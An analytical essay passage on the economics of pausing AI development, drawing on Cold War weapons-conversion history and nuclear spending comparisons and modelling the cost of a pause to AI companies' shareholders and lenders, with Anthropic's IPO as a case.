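In the fall of 2026 the government was still using conventional explosives in Nevada. The NNSA, the Energy Department agency that oversees the laboratories, announced an underground chemical explosion there on September 30 to improve its detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that the explosion imitated a decoupled nuclear test, a kind China is allegedly carrying out in secret. The following week, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site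 visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing China to let each country visit the other's nuclear sites.

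## Conversion plans for weapons workers

When Carter stopped production of the B-1 in June 1977, Lori Jones, a secretary at Rockwell, watched from a window as dozens of engineers left with their briefcases and boxes of belongings. She described the scene in the Los Angeles Times' *B-1 Legacy* (1993). The weapons laboratories eventually got billions of dollars a year to work without nuclear tests, but the government had no plan on that scale for Rockwell's engineers.

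Most cuts in weapons spending fall hardest on workers at a few plants and the towns around them, the kind of small group that Olson expected to fight back. Some peace campaigners decided that they would keep losing until those workers had other jobs. They therefore proposed economic conversion, the planned transfer of weapons workers and plants to civilian production.

### Melman's committees

Seymour Melman, a professor of industrial engineering at Columbia University, promoted conversion for decades. In *Two Futures for the American Economy*, around 1989, he argued that conversion plans had to be ready before large military cuts. He expected the cuts to disrupt millions of lives, and Congress to face a backlash if it made them without a plan. He also thought many Americans had "a downright fear of peace" because they couldn't imagine making a living without the Pentagon's money.

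Melman wanted the people at each site to write its conversion plan. He told Multinational Monitor, a magazine about large corporations, that every factory, laboratory and base with at least 100 people working for the military should have an "alternative use committee". Each committee would have at least eight members, with management and labor equally represented, according to the National Jobs for All Coalition's *Disarmament, Economic Conversion, and Jobs For All*. It would have access to all the company's data and would have a civilian plan ready before the military work ended. Workers would then get income support, retraining and help with moving.

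The companies would get no subsidy. Melman blamed military contracts for the companies' habit of running up costs. In *Human Security or National Defense*, the peace campaigner Birchard (1977) imagines a contract that guarantees a tank maker a profit of 10 percent of its costs. If each tank costs $500,000, the company earns $50,000 on it. If the company adds elaborate equipment, pays its managers more and lets the cost rise to $750,000, it earns $75,000. A company with those habits would struggle to sell buses or refrigerators.

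Congress had considered related ideas for decades. In 1959 Walter Reuther, the president of the United Auto Workers, proposed putting a 25 percent tax on military profits into a trust fund. Workers who lost their jobs or had to take worse ones would draw on the fund to keep their income at its average for the previous two years. A company could use the fund and stop paying the tax only if it converted.

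In the 1960s Senator George McGovern, who later opposed the B-1, took up conversion planning. His first bill would have set up a national commission to plan for cuts in military spending, and a Senate committee held hearings on it in May and June 1964 (Senate Committee on Commerce's *National Economic Conversion Commission* (1964)). By 1969 he had a bill with a trust fund modeled on Reuther's, and Melman testified for it.

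Ted Weiss, a New York Democrat, introduced a series of House bills in the 1980s that included Melman's committees. They came closest to passing in 1989, when the speaker of the House, Jim Wright, backed conversion and gave a bill the prominent number HR 101, according to *National Commission for Economic Conversion and Disarmament*, an encyclopedia entry on a group Melman helped to lead. But Wright resigned that June over an ethics investigation, and Congress never passed Weiss's plan. Two other Democrats with weapons workers near home, Sam Gejdenson of Connecticut and Nicholas Mavroules of Massachusetts, had narrower bills that didn't require advance planning. In 1990 Congress authorized $200 million for retraining and local planning but didn't create the committees. One of the proposals remaining by August 1993 would have created an office to give out information about conversion, but it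 stalled within two weeks (ProPublica's *Economic Conversion Clearinghouse Act* (1993)).

Melman blamed opposition to conversion on Pentagon managers, contractors who liked guaranteed profits, and members of Congress who had become "marketing managers" for their local plants. His own plan made the opposition worse, because companies would have to open their books and share control with their employees to prepare for cuts that might never come. A representative who supported a committee to plan for the end of a missile program could also seem to be giving up on the missile.

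### The Lucas plan

A group of British weapons workers wrote the kind of plan Melman wanted, without waiting for a law. Lucas Aerospace made fuel systems and other aircraft equipment at 13 sites, and about half its output was military. *Socially Useful Production in the Defence Industry* (McLoughlin, 2017), a history that draws on declassified government files, reports that the company shed 5,000 jobs between 1970 and 1975. Shop stewards, the workers' union representatives, formed a joint "combine" committee across the sites. In November 1974 they met Tony Benn, the Labour government's industry secretary, who encouraged them.

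The workers at each site suggested products they could make with their existing skills. In January 1976 the committee presented about 200 pages of proposals, covering 150 products, in a room above a London pub. They included:

- a small vehicle for children with spina bifida;
- kidney dialysis machines;
- heat pumps, which warm a building with the same mechanism that cools a refrigerator;
- a bus that could also run on railway tracks;
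- wind turbines and hybrid power packs.

The *Lucas Aerospace Combine Shop Steward Committee Corporate Plan* (1976) aimed to protect members' jobs if the aerospace industry shrank further, and to make some things that were useful to the community.

Management rejected the plan about three months later. It said, fairly, that defense cuts had hardly affected the company. The government planned to cut about 10,000 aerospace jobs over five years, only 4 percent of the national total, and Lucas expected £200 million of military orders over the next decade. The company also objected to the idea that military aircraft weren't socially useful. It refused to negotiate with the combine and told the workers to go through their local union channels.

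Mike Cooley, one of the committee's leaders, thought the company was really worried about losing power to its workers. That was probably part of it. But Lucas could have built a heat pump without conceding anything to the committee, so it presumably also doubted that the products would be profitable.

The government also doubted the plan. Les Huckfield, a junior industry minister, told Labour colleagues that a large switch to civilian work would take about five years and heavy investment in new markets. He also worried that the new products would take jobs from workers who already made similar things. Ministers kept referring the combine to the engineering unions' national confederation, which replied that its constitution had no provision for recognizing combine committees. The confederation then held its own talks with the company about jobs.

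Grahame Thompson made the best criticism in a sympathetic 1982 review in the magazine Marxism Today. He thought 150 products were far too many, and that the workers had shown they could build them but not that anyone would buy them at a price that covered the cost. Heat pumps, wind turbines and hybrid engines did become big industries, but decades later, so a company that followed the engineers' advice in 1976 might have gone bankrupt waiting for customers.

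Boeing did try something similar at its Vertol helicopter plant near Philadelphia, which switched to making trolley cars as the Vietnam War wound down. Birchard counts this as a success for conversion, although he admits that Boeing started planning too late and fired much of the workforce. The trolleys broke down so often in Boston and San Francisco that Boeing left the business.

### Would the same money create more jobs?

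To win workers' votes, campaigners against the B-1 made the simpler argument that the government could create more jobs by spending the bomber's budget on almost anything else. Their best evidence came from Rockwell, which had paid Chase Econometric Associates, a subsidiary of Chase Manhattan Bank, to study the bomber's effect on the economy. Gordon Adams published some of the results in 1976, and Birchard repeats them. Chase found that the same money would create 57,000 more jobs than the B-1 if spent on housing, 40,000 more if spent on public works, and 19,000 more if used for a tax cut.

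Rockwell preferred to talk about where the B-1 bomber's jobs were, and it produced a state-by-state estimate at a congressman's request. Jerry Syverson, who ran the company's B-1 publicity, later complained that people had forgotten that a weapon is there for deterrence, not to create jobs.

The federal Bureau of Labor Statistics reached a conclusion similar to Chase's using a model of 132 industries. The model starts with a purchase, such as a bomber, and calculates what the bomber's maker buys from other industries, what those industries buy in turn, and so on. It then multiplies each industry's extra output by the number of workers it needs per dollar of output. The table shows the total jobs for each $1 billion in the mid-1970s, as Birchard reports them.

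| Use of $1 billion | Jobs | Cost per job |
|---|---|---|
| Military | 76,000 | $13,200 |
| Construction | 100,000 | $10,000 |
| Consumer spending after a tax cut | 112,000 | $8,900 |
| Health | 139,000 | $7,200 |
| Education | 187,000 | $5,300 |

More recently, the economist Heidi Garrett-Peltier estimated in *Job Opportunity Cost of War* (2017) that $1 million of military spending supported about seven jobs, while the same amount supported about 14 in health care and 15 in education.

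These comparisons are probably right about the number of jobs, but they count a part-time school aide and an aerospace engineer as one job each. Weapons spending creates fewer jobs partly because the materials are expensive and partly because the jobs pay well, which is why the workers want to keep them. The comparisons also depend on Congress spending the savings or returning them to taxpayers. If Congress reduces the deficit instead, the other jobs may not appear.

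The new jobs would also go mostly to different people. Lloyd Dumas, a colleague of Melman's, estimated in 1970 that almost all of the roughly 500,000 scientists and engineers in military industry could qualify for other work within 18 months, with high school teaching first on his list. Many of them would have taken a large pay cut. The people building wings in Nashville knew their jobs were at risk and could write to Congress, but the 57,000 extra people who would have worked on housing couldn't do the same because they didn't know they would get those jobs.

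### What happened when spending fell

The government already had some experience helping towns that lost military work. In 1961 the Pentagon set up an Office of Economic Adjustment for communities near bases it was closing. The office helped them plan new uses for the runways and buildings, such as airports, colleges and industrial parks. By 1973 it had finished work in 61 communities, which had lost 82,000 civilian jobs and gained 162,000. Only seven of them had lost more jobs than they gained.

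Those figures come from the office itself, and they leave out military personnel. The office counted Salina, Kansas, as a success because the former air base there ended up with 3,050 civilian jobs, almost ten times the 327 it had lost. But the base had also employed 4,700 military personnel, who spent money in town. Many of the new jobs might have come to these communities anyway in the booming 1960s. Even so, the results suggest that a town can recover from a closure when it gets cheap land, buildings and some time to plan.

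U.S. military spending, adjusted for inflation, fell by about a third between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s. Melman had called the prospects for cuts "clearly remote" without conversion planning, but the Soviet Union collapsed and Congress made the cuts without the committees he had proposed.

Congress closed military bases by changing how it voted. For a decade, members had blocked nearly all major closures because each fought for the base at home. From 1988, an independent commission drew up a list of closures, and Congress could only accept or reject the whole list. Members could vote against it and tell voters so, even if the closures went ahead. Four rounds of this closed nearly 100 major bases by the end of the 1990s. The new voting procedure did more than compensation to overcome local interests, although the towns did get help afterwards.

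The Clinton administration's Technology Reinvestment Project, led by the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, shared the cost of companies' research on products with both military and civilian uses. The American Institute of Physics's *House Subcommittee Hears Administration’s Defense Conversion Plans* (1993) describes a hearing that July on ARPA's efforts to help defense firms find commercial customers. Melman had warned four years earlier that the Pentagon would offer this kind of program, which he called "false conversion". The project paid for technology, and a company could take the money and still lay off its workers. Congress ended the project within a few years. Most big contractors adjusted by merging or selling out. Rockwell, for example, sold its aerospace and defense business to Boeing in 1996.

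Rockwell's workers had a harder time. The B-1 program employed about 55,000 people across the country at its peak in the 1980s, but only about 1,500 by 1993. Bruce Warden, a programmer who lost his job in 1990, was earning $18,000 a year as a security guard supervisor, half his old pay. A mechanic who traveled the country for short jobs had gone on food stamps. An older engineer had a good pension but spent two years getting used to retirement. The executive who had run the program nevertheless believed that everyone who worked on it was better off.

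A reporter chose these people, so their cases can't show what happened to the typical worker. But a well-known study of other industries, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan's *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), found that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who left struggling firms were still earning about 25 percent less several years later. Eighteen months of retraining or a few months of unemployment pay covers only a small part of such a loss.

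Melman's case for advance planning holds up better than his political forecast. Rockwell knew for years that B-1 production would end with the hundredth plane, yet it usually gave employees two to four weeks to find another job in the company. Ellie Waller, who prepared the layoff papers, once listened to an engineer announce that his wife was pregnant when Waller knew he had three weeks left in his job.

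### What compensation for an AI pause would have to cover

Among workers affected by a pause in training more capable AI systems, the construction trades probably have the most to lose. Building a data center takes large crews of electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers for a year or two. If companies responded to a pause by canceling new sites, these workers would lose their jobs first. They would also be easier to help than B-1 engineers were, because they are used to moving from one project to the next and could build power lines, factories or hospitals without retraining. Like the auto workers, many belong to unions that can speak for them in Washington.

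A data center has far fewer permanent staff, because most of the money goes into machines. They are mainly technicians, guards and people who look after the power and cooling. Unlike workers at a bomber factory with no orders, most of them could keep working during a pause, because the chips that companies buy to train new models can also run existing ones for customers.

Using training chips to run existing models has limits. Companies often pay extra for very fast connections among training chips, and running existing models doesn't need all of that speed. If every developer made the switch at once, the price of computing could also fall sharply, which would hurt owners and lenders before it hurt technicians.

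Among the developers' own employees, people who sell and maintain existing products would still have work. Researchers who train the largest models would lose the main part of their job, though they could find another job more easily than Warden did. For many of them, the bigger loss would be in the value of their shares, as it would be for outside shareholders.

Supporting the workers would cost much less than compensating the owners. If a pause put 100,000 construction workers out of work and the government paid each of them $80,000 a year for two years, the total would be $16 billion, about 2 percent of what five large technology companies are spending on capital projects in 2026.

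A trust fund like Reuther's could pay for it. A tax on profits would raise little from AI developers that lose money, but a 1 percent levy on those five companies' capital spending would raise about $8 billion a year at the current rate of spending, enough to cover the $16 billion in two years. The government would have to collect the money before a pause, because the spending might collapse once the pause began.

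The right plan also depends on how long a pause lasts. Melman planned for weapons work that would never come back, so he emphasized new products and new careers. An electrician facing a six-month pause mostly needs wages. If nobody knows how long the pause will last, workers have to choose between waiting for their old jobs and starting again somewhere else, and a plan would have to support either choice.

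Even a well-funded plan might not win the unions' support in advance. By 1975 the B-1's supporters were counting on a later president of Reuther's union to help them lobby for the bomber, which offered the union's members work right away.

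## AI capital spending compared with nuclear weapons spending

Supporting construction workers through a pause would cost little compared with what AI companies are spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment) of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. After adjusting for inflation, that is about 3.6 times what the United States spent on nuclear weapons in an average year from 1940 to 1996. But as a share of the American economy, which was much smaller then, the two amounts are nearly equal.

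### What nuclear weapons cost

The US government had never added up what its nuclear weapons cost, so for half a century nobody knew the total. Stephen Schwartz, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, led a four-year project to calculate it, which produced the book *Atomic Audit* in 1998. *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal* (Schwartz, 1998) puts the total at nearly $5.5 trillion from 1940 through 1996, in 1996 dollars. Including the future cost of dismantling weapons and cleaning up waste raises it to $5.8 trillion, according to the Brookings Institution's *Estimated Minimum Incurred Costs of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Programs, 1940-1996* (1998).

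Bombs were a small part of nuclear weapons spending. Tyler (1999), in *Atomic Accountant*, gives $409 billion for making warheads and $3.2 trillion for the aircraft, missiles, submarines and other systems that would deliver them. Air defenses cost more than $400 billion, much of it spent after the government had learned that the Soviet bomber force was not a large threat.

Schwartz calls the total a minimum. He was most uncertain about how to count ordinary military units that also had nuclear weapons, such as Army divisions with atomic artillery. His team attributed 15 percent of the cost of these forces to nuclear weapons, which came to $1.2 trillion. Using 20 percent would have added $400 billion, and Schwartz suspected that the true share in the 1950s and 1960s was much higher. Even with the cautious 15 percent figure, nuclear weapons accounted for about 29 percent of US military spending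 in the period, according to *Nuclear Reckoning*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology.

The United States now spends less on nuclear weapons, though the amount is rising. The Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025) estimates that current plans would cost $946 billion over ten years, or about $95 billion a year. The total includes $129 billion for cost overruns like those of past programs. It leaves out environmental cleanup, which *Atomic Audit* included, and a large recent increase in the cost of Sentinel, the missile due to replace the Minuteman.

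*Premeditated* (2026), an annual report from the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), estimates that the nine nuclear-armed countries spent $118.8 billion on nuclear weapons in 2025, of which the United States spent $69.2 billion. Some of the other countries' figures are educated guesses. For example, China doesn't publish its nuclear budget, so ICAN assumed that it was 4 percent of Chinese military spending.

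### What the AI companies are spending

The four hyperscalers raised their spending plans during 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compiled what they told investors:

| Company | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
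| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The AI companies spent more than $210 billion from July through September, 84 percent more than in the same months of 2025. At that rate, their spending would match the ten-year budget for American nuclear forces in under 14 months.

Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. The research firm TrendForce also counts Oracle and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. It expects the nine companies to spend $957 billion in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

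Much of this money buys things that don't last long. S&P Global (2026) reported that Alphabet planned to spend around 60 percent of its 2026 budget on servers. Alphabet expects servers and networking equipment to be useful for six years, and data centers for seven to 40. The Air Force has contracts to keep the Minuteman III missile in service for a total of about 75 years, according to ICAN. When Congress stopped buying MX missiles, the Air Force still had 50 of them. If a government stopped the sale of new AI chips, the companies would keep the chips they had, but many would be worn out or obsolete within several years. AI companies therefore depend on new purchases much more than a nuclear arsenal does.

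### Three trillion dollars of promises

The companies have also promised to spend much more. The Federal Reserve counted over $3 trillion in commitments at seven large firms. Morgan Stanley separately reached a similar total, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). The bank found $1.1 trillion in data center leases that hadn't started and $1.7 trillion in agreements to buy things like chips, memory and networking gear.

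Alphabet alone had $924 billion in purchase commitments at the end of September, nearly as much as the United States plans to spend on nuclear forces over ten years. ICAN counted at least $401 billion in outstanding nuclear weapons contracts with at least 25 companies around the world.

Much of the $3 trillion will become capital spending when the chips and buildings arrive, so adding it to the capital spending figures would count that money twice. Lichtenberg notes that the companies also report these commitments without discounting future payments. A lease that costs $100 million a year for 15 years counts as $1.5 billion, but at 6 percent interest, a company could cover all the payments by setting aside about $970 million when the lease begins.

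Some of the money may never be paid. A tenant starts paying only when the landlord hands over a working building, and Sean (2026) reports in the newsletter article *Leases Not Yet Commenced* that some of Microsoft's leases won't start until fiscal 2034 and some of Meta's until 2036. Depending on its terms, a lease may let the tenant leave if the building is late. The companies could also try to renegotiate, although a supplier that has already built a factory to fill an order would resist.

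### The comparison in dollars and as a share of GDP

The nuclear total of $5.48 trillion is in 1996 dollars, so it has to be adjusted for inflation before the two industries can be compared. The US consumer price index averaged 156.9 in 1996 and stood at 324.8 in September 2025. Assuming prices have risen by about 3 percent since then, they are now 2.13 times as high as in 1996. That makes the nuclear total about $11.7 trillion in today's money, an average of $205 billion a year over the 57 years from 1940 through 1996. The midpoint of the four companies' forecasts, $730 billion, is 3.6 times that average.

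The choice of price index makes little difference. The price index for the whole economy rose more slowly than consumer prices, by a factor of a little under two, and using it would raise the ratio to about 3.9. The choice of nuclear figure matters far more:

| Nuclear spending | Amount per year | Four companies' 2026 spending as a multiple | Source for nuclear figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, average for 1940–1996, in 2026 dollars | $205 billion | 3.6 | Schwartz |
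| All nine nuclear-armed countries, 2025 | $119 billion | 6.1 | ICAN |
| United States, average planned for 2025–2034 | $95 billion | 7.7 | Congressional Budget Office |
| United States, 2025 | $69 billion | 10.5 | ICAN |

AI capital spending and Cold War spending on nuclear weapons are much closer as shares of the economy than in dollars. The United States spent about 2.5 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP) on nuclear weapons from 1940 through 1996, when GDP totaled roughly $215 trillion in 1996 dollars. The four companies' capital spending in 2026 is about 2.3 percent of that year's GDP of about $32 trillion. If they spend a trillion dollars in 2027, their share will rise to about 3 percent.

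The 2.5 percent figure probably understates the nuclear burden in the early Cold War. Adding up all 57 years gives the most weight to the later ones, when the economy was larger and the same arsenal cost a smaller share of GDP. In 2025, American nuclear spending was about 0.2 percent of GDP.

Dollars are the better measure of what an industry can afford to spend on politics, while share of GDP is the better measure of how many people's incomes depend on the industry, and so of how much a government would risk by stopping it. AI is about as big as the nuclear program was as a share of GDP, but it is much newer. The four companies' capital spending over their entire history is a little over $2 trillion, about a sixth of the nuclear total.

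### Where the comparison is weak

Some of the capital spending has nothing to do with AI. In the third quarter, about $51 billion of Amazon's $79 billion went to its cloud division, and much of the rest went to its retail business. Removing Amazon's non-cloud share for the whole year would lower the four companies' total to about $650 billion and the ratio to 3.2. The cloud divisions also run ordinary websites and company databases, and the companies don't say exactly how much of their spending is for AI. AI spending would have to be less than 28 percent of the total to fall below the nuclear average, which is very unlikely because the companies mostly attribute the recent increases to AI.

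The nuclear total covers more kinds of cost. It includes the pay of bomber crews, fuel, guards and waste management, whereas capital expenditure leaves out the salaries of AI researchers and the electricity their models use. The closest nuclear equivalent to capital expenditure today is the $460 billion that the Congressional Budget Office expects the government to spend on modernizing weapons and facilities over ten years. The four companies are spending about 16 times as much per year.

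It also isn't quite fair to compare a record year for AI with an average that includes 1940, when American atomic research had barely started. Comparing it with the most expensive years of the Cold War would give a lower ratio.

American taxpayers paid for the nuclear weapons and expected no income from them. Private companies pay for the data centers, with some help from tax breaks, and hope to earn the money back from customers in many countries. They also build many of the data centers outside the United States, so dividing all their spending by American GDP overstates how much of the American economy depends on it.

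### How much power the money buys

Being larger gives an industry little advantage in lobbying, because lobbying is so cheap. The companies in ICAN's report paid lobbyists in the United States and France more than $138 million in 2025. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta put that much into capital projects in less than two hours. The weapons makers could already afford to send a lobbyist to every office in Congress, and an industry several times as large has the same number of legislators to lobby.

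The share of its business that a company would lose from restraint probably matters more. Boeing got 0.7 percent of its 2025 revenue from nuclear weapons work, General Dynamics 5.7 percent and Northrop Grumman 7.6 percent, so some of that $138 million must have gone to lobbying on other subjects. OpenAI and Anthropic have little business apart from AI, so they have more reason to fight a limit than Boeing has to fight for a missile. The hyperscalers are in between, because they could still sell advertising, groceries and office software during a pause.

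In *Atomic Audit*, Schwartz says that in more than half a century Congress acted to end nuclear weapons programs "only a handful of times" and never held a hearing or vote on the cost of the whole effort. He thinks this was partly because nobody had compiled the cost. AI companies publish their spending every three months, so their opponents at least know how much it is. Schwartz includes "pork barrel politics" among the reasons the nuclear arsenal grew so large, along with secrecy, exaggerated fear of the Soviet Union and the desire to stay ahead of it. As that fear faded, annual spending fell by 39 percent between 1990 and 1998, although many of the contractors were still in business.

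The size of the AI buildout makes it more expensive to stop, mainly because other companies borrow against the hyperscalers' spending commitments. Developers borrow against signed leases, and a memory maker can borrow against a large chip order. If a pause cancelled the leases or orders, these companies would still owe the debt, so they and their lenders would have a reason to oppose the pause. This group is growing quickly. Alphabet's leases that were signed but had not yet started grew by 53 percent in one quarter, according to Sean. Les AuCoin warned during the MX debate that Congress had never permanently cancelled a weapon after a certain stage of funding, which is a reason for AI campaigners to act early.

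AI companies depend on lenders in a way that nuclear weapons programs never did. The Air Force, for example, didn't have to convince bond investors that the B-1 would make a profit. The four hyperscalers' combined free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, was $62 billion in the year to September, down 70 percent from a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative for all of them except Microsoft. By October, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing in 2026, Lichtenberg reports, and this debt made up about 31 percent of the year's investment-grade borrowing by nonfinancial companies.

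In September and October, the Federal Reserve surveyed 23 people at banks, investment funds and similar firms, and 87 percent of them named AI as a notable risk to the financial system, up from 50 percent in the spring. Campaigners probably can't persuade lenders with arguments about safety, but a delayed permit might deter them. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data center capacity. Nothing suggests that protesters caused those delays, but the cut shows that spending slows when buildings are late.

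A lender that has put money into a project usually wants it finished, and may lobby for that. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data center developers, utilities and related borrowers, so they could be powerful opponents of a pause. Banks have more freedom over money they haven't yet lent. The Chicago Fed reported that in late 2025 large banks had promised about $450 billion in business credit to AI-related borrowers, who had drawn about $150 billion of it. A bank generally has to honor a credit line it has granted, but it can refuse to renew the line or to finance the next site.

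If enough lenders refused to finance AI, they could slow its development without any new law. But their aim would be to avoid losses, so they would start lending again as soon as AI looked profitable, whether or not it had become safer.

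## What a pause would do to AI company valuations

An AI company's lenders expect a fixed sum back, while its shareholders own whatever is left after everyone else is paid. Little is left so far, and the shares are valuable because investors expect very large profits in the 2030s. A pause could therefore wipe out much of their value even if no data centers closed. Share prices would fall as soon as investors thought a pause was likely, which gives shareholders a reason to fight it early.

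### What the share prices assume

Anthropic's finances are unusually easy to study because it had to publish them before its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Operating expenses grew even faster than revenue that quarter, and a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter became a $567 million loss. Anthropic mainly blamed computing it had bought on short contracts, which costs much more than under its multi-year deals.

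Anthropic's net loss of $23.3 billion looks worse than it is, because most of it came from notes that investors could convert into shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules treat that increase as an expense.

Anthropic's IPO price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). On December 3, two weeks after trading began, the shares reached $122 and the company was worth nearly $2.2 trillion, according to ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026). 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) gives a figure of $1.57 trillion for the same day, apparently because it counts about 13 billion shares instead of 18 billion. OpenAI is still private and has lowered its target valuation to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5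 Billion* (2026). Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly everyone in the industry, first reached a valuation of $5 trillion in October 2025.

Anthropic's $2.2 trillion valuation is about 32 times its yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate. Before the IPO, Aswath Damodaran, a New York University professor known for valuing companies, thought $1.48 trillion was fair. His estimate assumes revenue of close to $1 trillion by 2036, which would take growth of about 31 percent a year for ten years. His worst case for 2036 was $200 billion.

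Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, calculated what an investor who bought at a $2 trillion valuation would earn over ten years if Anthropic eventually grew as fast as Alphabet did in its best decade. If revenue next year is about $82 billion, the investor earns 2.2 to 4.5 percent a year, less than a Treasury bond pays. If revenue is about $193 billion, the investor earns 11.4 to 13.9 percent a year. A single disappointing year would therefore make the shares a bad investment.

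In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, the finance professor Phalippou (2026) thinks all such forecasts are guesswork, because nobody knows what the AI industry will look like in five years. He may be right, in which case nobody can say how many dollars a pause would cost Anthropic's shareholders either. But we can still work out which kinds of restraint would cost them most.

### Delayed growth and lost growth

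Investors value a company by adding up the cash they expect it to produce, discounting cash that arrives later because they could have invested the money elsewhere in the meantime. At a discount rate of 12 percent, $1 arriving in *n* years is worth $1/1.12ⁿ today. If cash flow grows by 4 percent a year forever, the whole stream is worth next year's cash divided by 0.12 − 0.04, or 12.5 times that amount.

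A hypothetical company produced $10 billion of cash last year. Investors expect this to grow by 40 percent a year for five years, to about $54 billion, and by 4 percent a year after that. The cash from the first five years is worth $103 billion today and the cash from all later years $397 billion, for a total of about $499 billion. Nearly 80 percent of the company's value comes from cash it will produce more than five years from now.

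A pause could delay or prevent this growth. The table shows both cases, first for a company with no debt and then for one that owes $100 billion.

| What happens to cash flow | Value | Loss | Value to shareholders after $100 billion of debt | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% growth for five years, then 4% | $499 billion | – | $399 billion | – |
| Two flat years, then the same growth | $415 billion | 17% | $315 billion | 21% |
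| Ten flat years, then the same growth | $217 billion | 56% | $117 billion | 71% |
| 4% growth from the start | $130 billion | 74% | $30 billion | 92% |

Two years without growth cost shareholders less than many of them might expect, because the profitable years still come. A permanent limit costs them over four times as much, even though the company's cash flow never falls. Some campaigns want a policy closer to the third row. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible.

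Investors also wouldn't know in advance which row would apply. If they saw a one-in-four chance that a two-year pause would end with growth of only 4 percent, the debt-free company would lose about 32 percent of its value instead of 17 percent. A pause with a fixed end date would therefore frighten shareholders less than one that lasts until companies can prove their systems are safe. This is awkward for campaigners because a fixed date would end the pause whether or not the systems were safe.

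### Bills that arrive anyway

Debt makes every loss in the table larger because the company owes the same amount whether or not it grows. A contract to buy computing can have the same effect. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. It is due to spend about half of that before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

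Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. It owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses their computers, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. But its own customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Five of them provide a quarter of its revenue, according to Damodaran (2026) in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*.

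If a pause froze Anthropic's revenue at $17 billion a quarter until the end of 2030, the company would take in $289 billion and owe about $447.5 billion under its existing commitments. That would leave it $158 billion short before it paid any salaries. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the IPO and a private share sale raised up to $119.5 billion more. Together, these funds would cover the gap and leave about $108 billion for more than four years of other costs. Anthropic might survive such a freeze, but only by spending most of the money investors gave it to grow.

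Anthropic could probably avoid some of the bills, because about $213.8 billion of the commitments come from arrangements that it can end or that depend on conditions nobody has met yet. Its payments to the cloud companies, like rent on a new data center, also start only on delivery, Sean notes, so a pause that delayed construction would delay them too.

If a developer couldn't pay its bills during a pause, the companies it owed would lose money. OpenAI looks more exposed than Anthropic. It had an operating loss of $12.3 billion in a quarter when it took in nearly $7 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. Nvidia and Oracle are counting on OpenAI to buy the computing it has promised to buy. Developers would also need fewer new chips during a pause, so Nvidia's shareholders could be hurt more than those of some developers.

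### A six-week trial

A small test came on November 30, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned settings someone would need to steal the model. Current models stayed on sale, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

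Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). They closed up 15.9 percent, according to *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (AiSeek, 2026).

The test can't show that investors like pauses, because rumors that Anthropic's AI had found a way to defeat encryption had spread over the weekend, and some buyers were probably betting on those. The delay was also too short to matter much. For the invented company with no debt, six weeks of flat cash flow would reduce the value by about 1 percent, and Anthropic's shares often move by more than that in a single morning. They had reached $73.85 the week before.

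The result does count against the claim that investors would punish any company that slowed down for safety. The shares rose even though Anthropic said it might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

### Who owns the losses

Climate researchers have studied a similar problem for over a decade. Investors price oil companies' shares as if the companies will sell most of their reserves, but governments can't meet their climate targets if that much oil is sold. If governments enforce the targets, some wells and pipelines become stranded assets, which are investments that lose their value early because policy, technology or demand changes.

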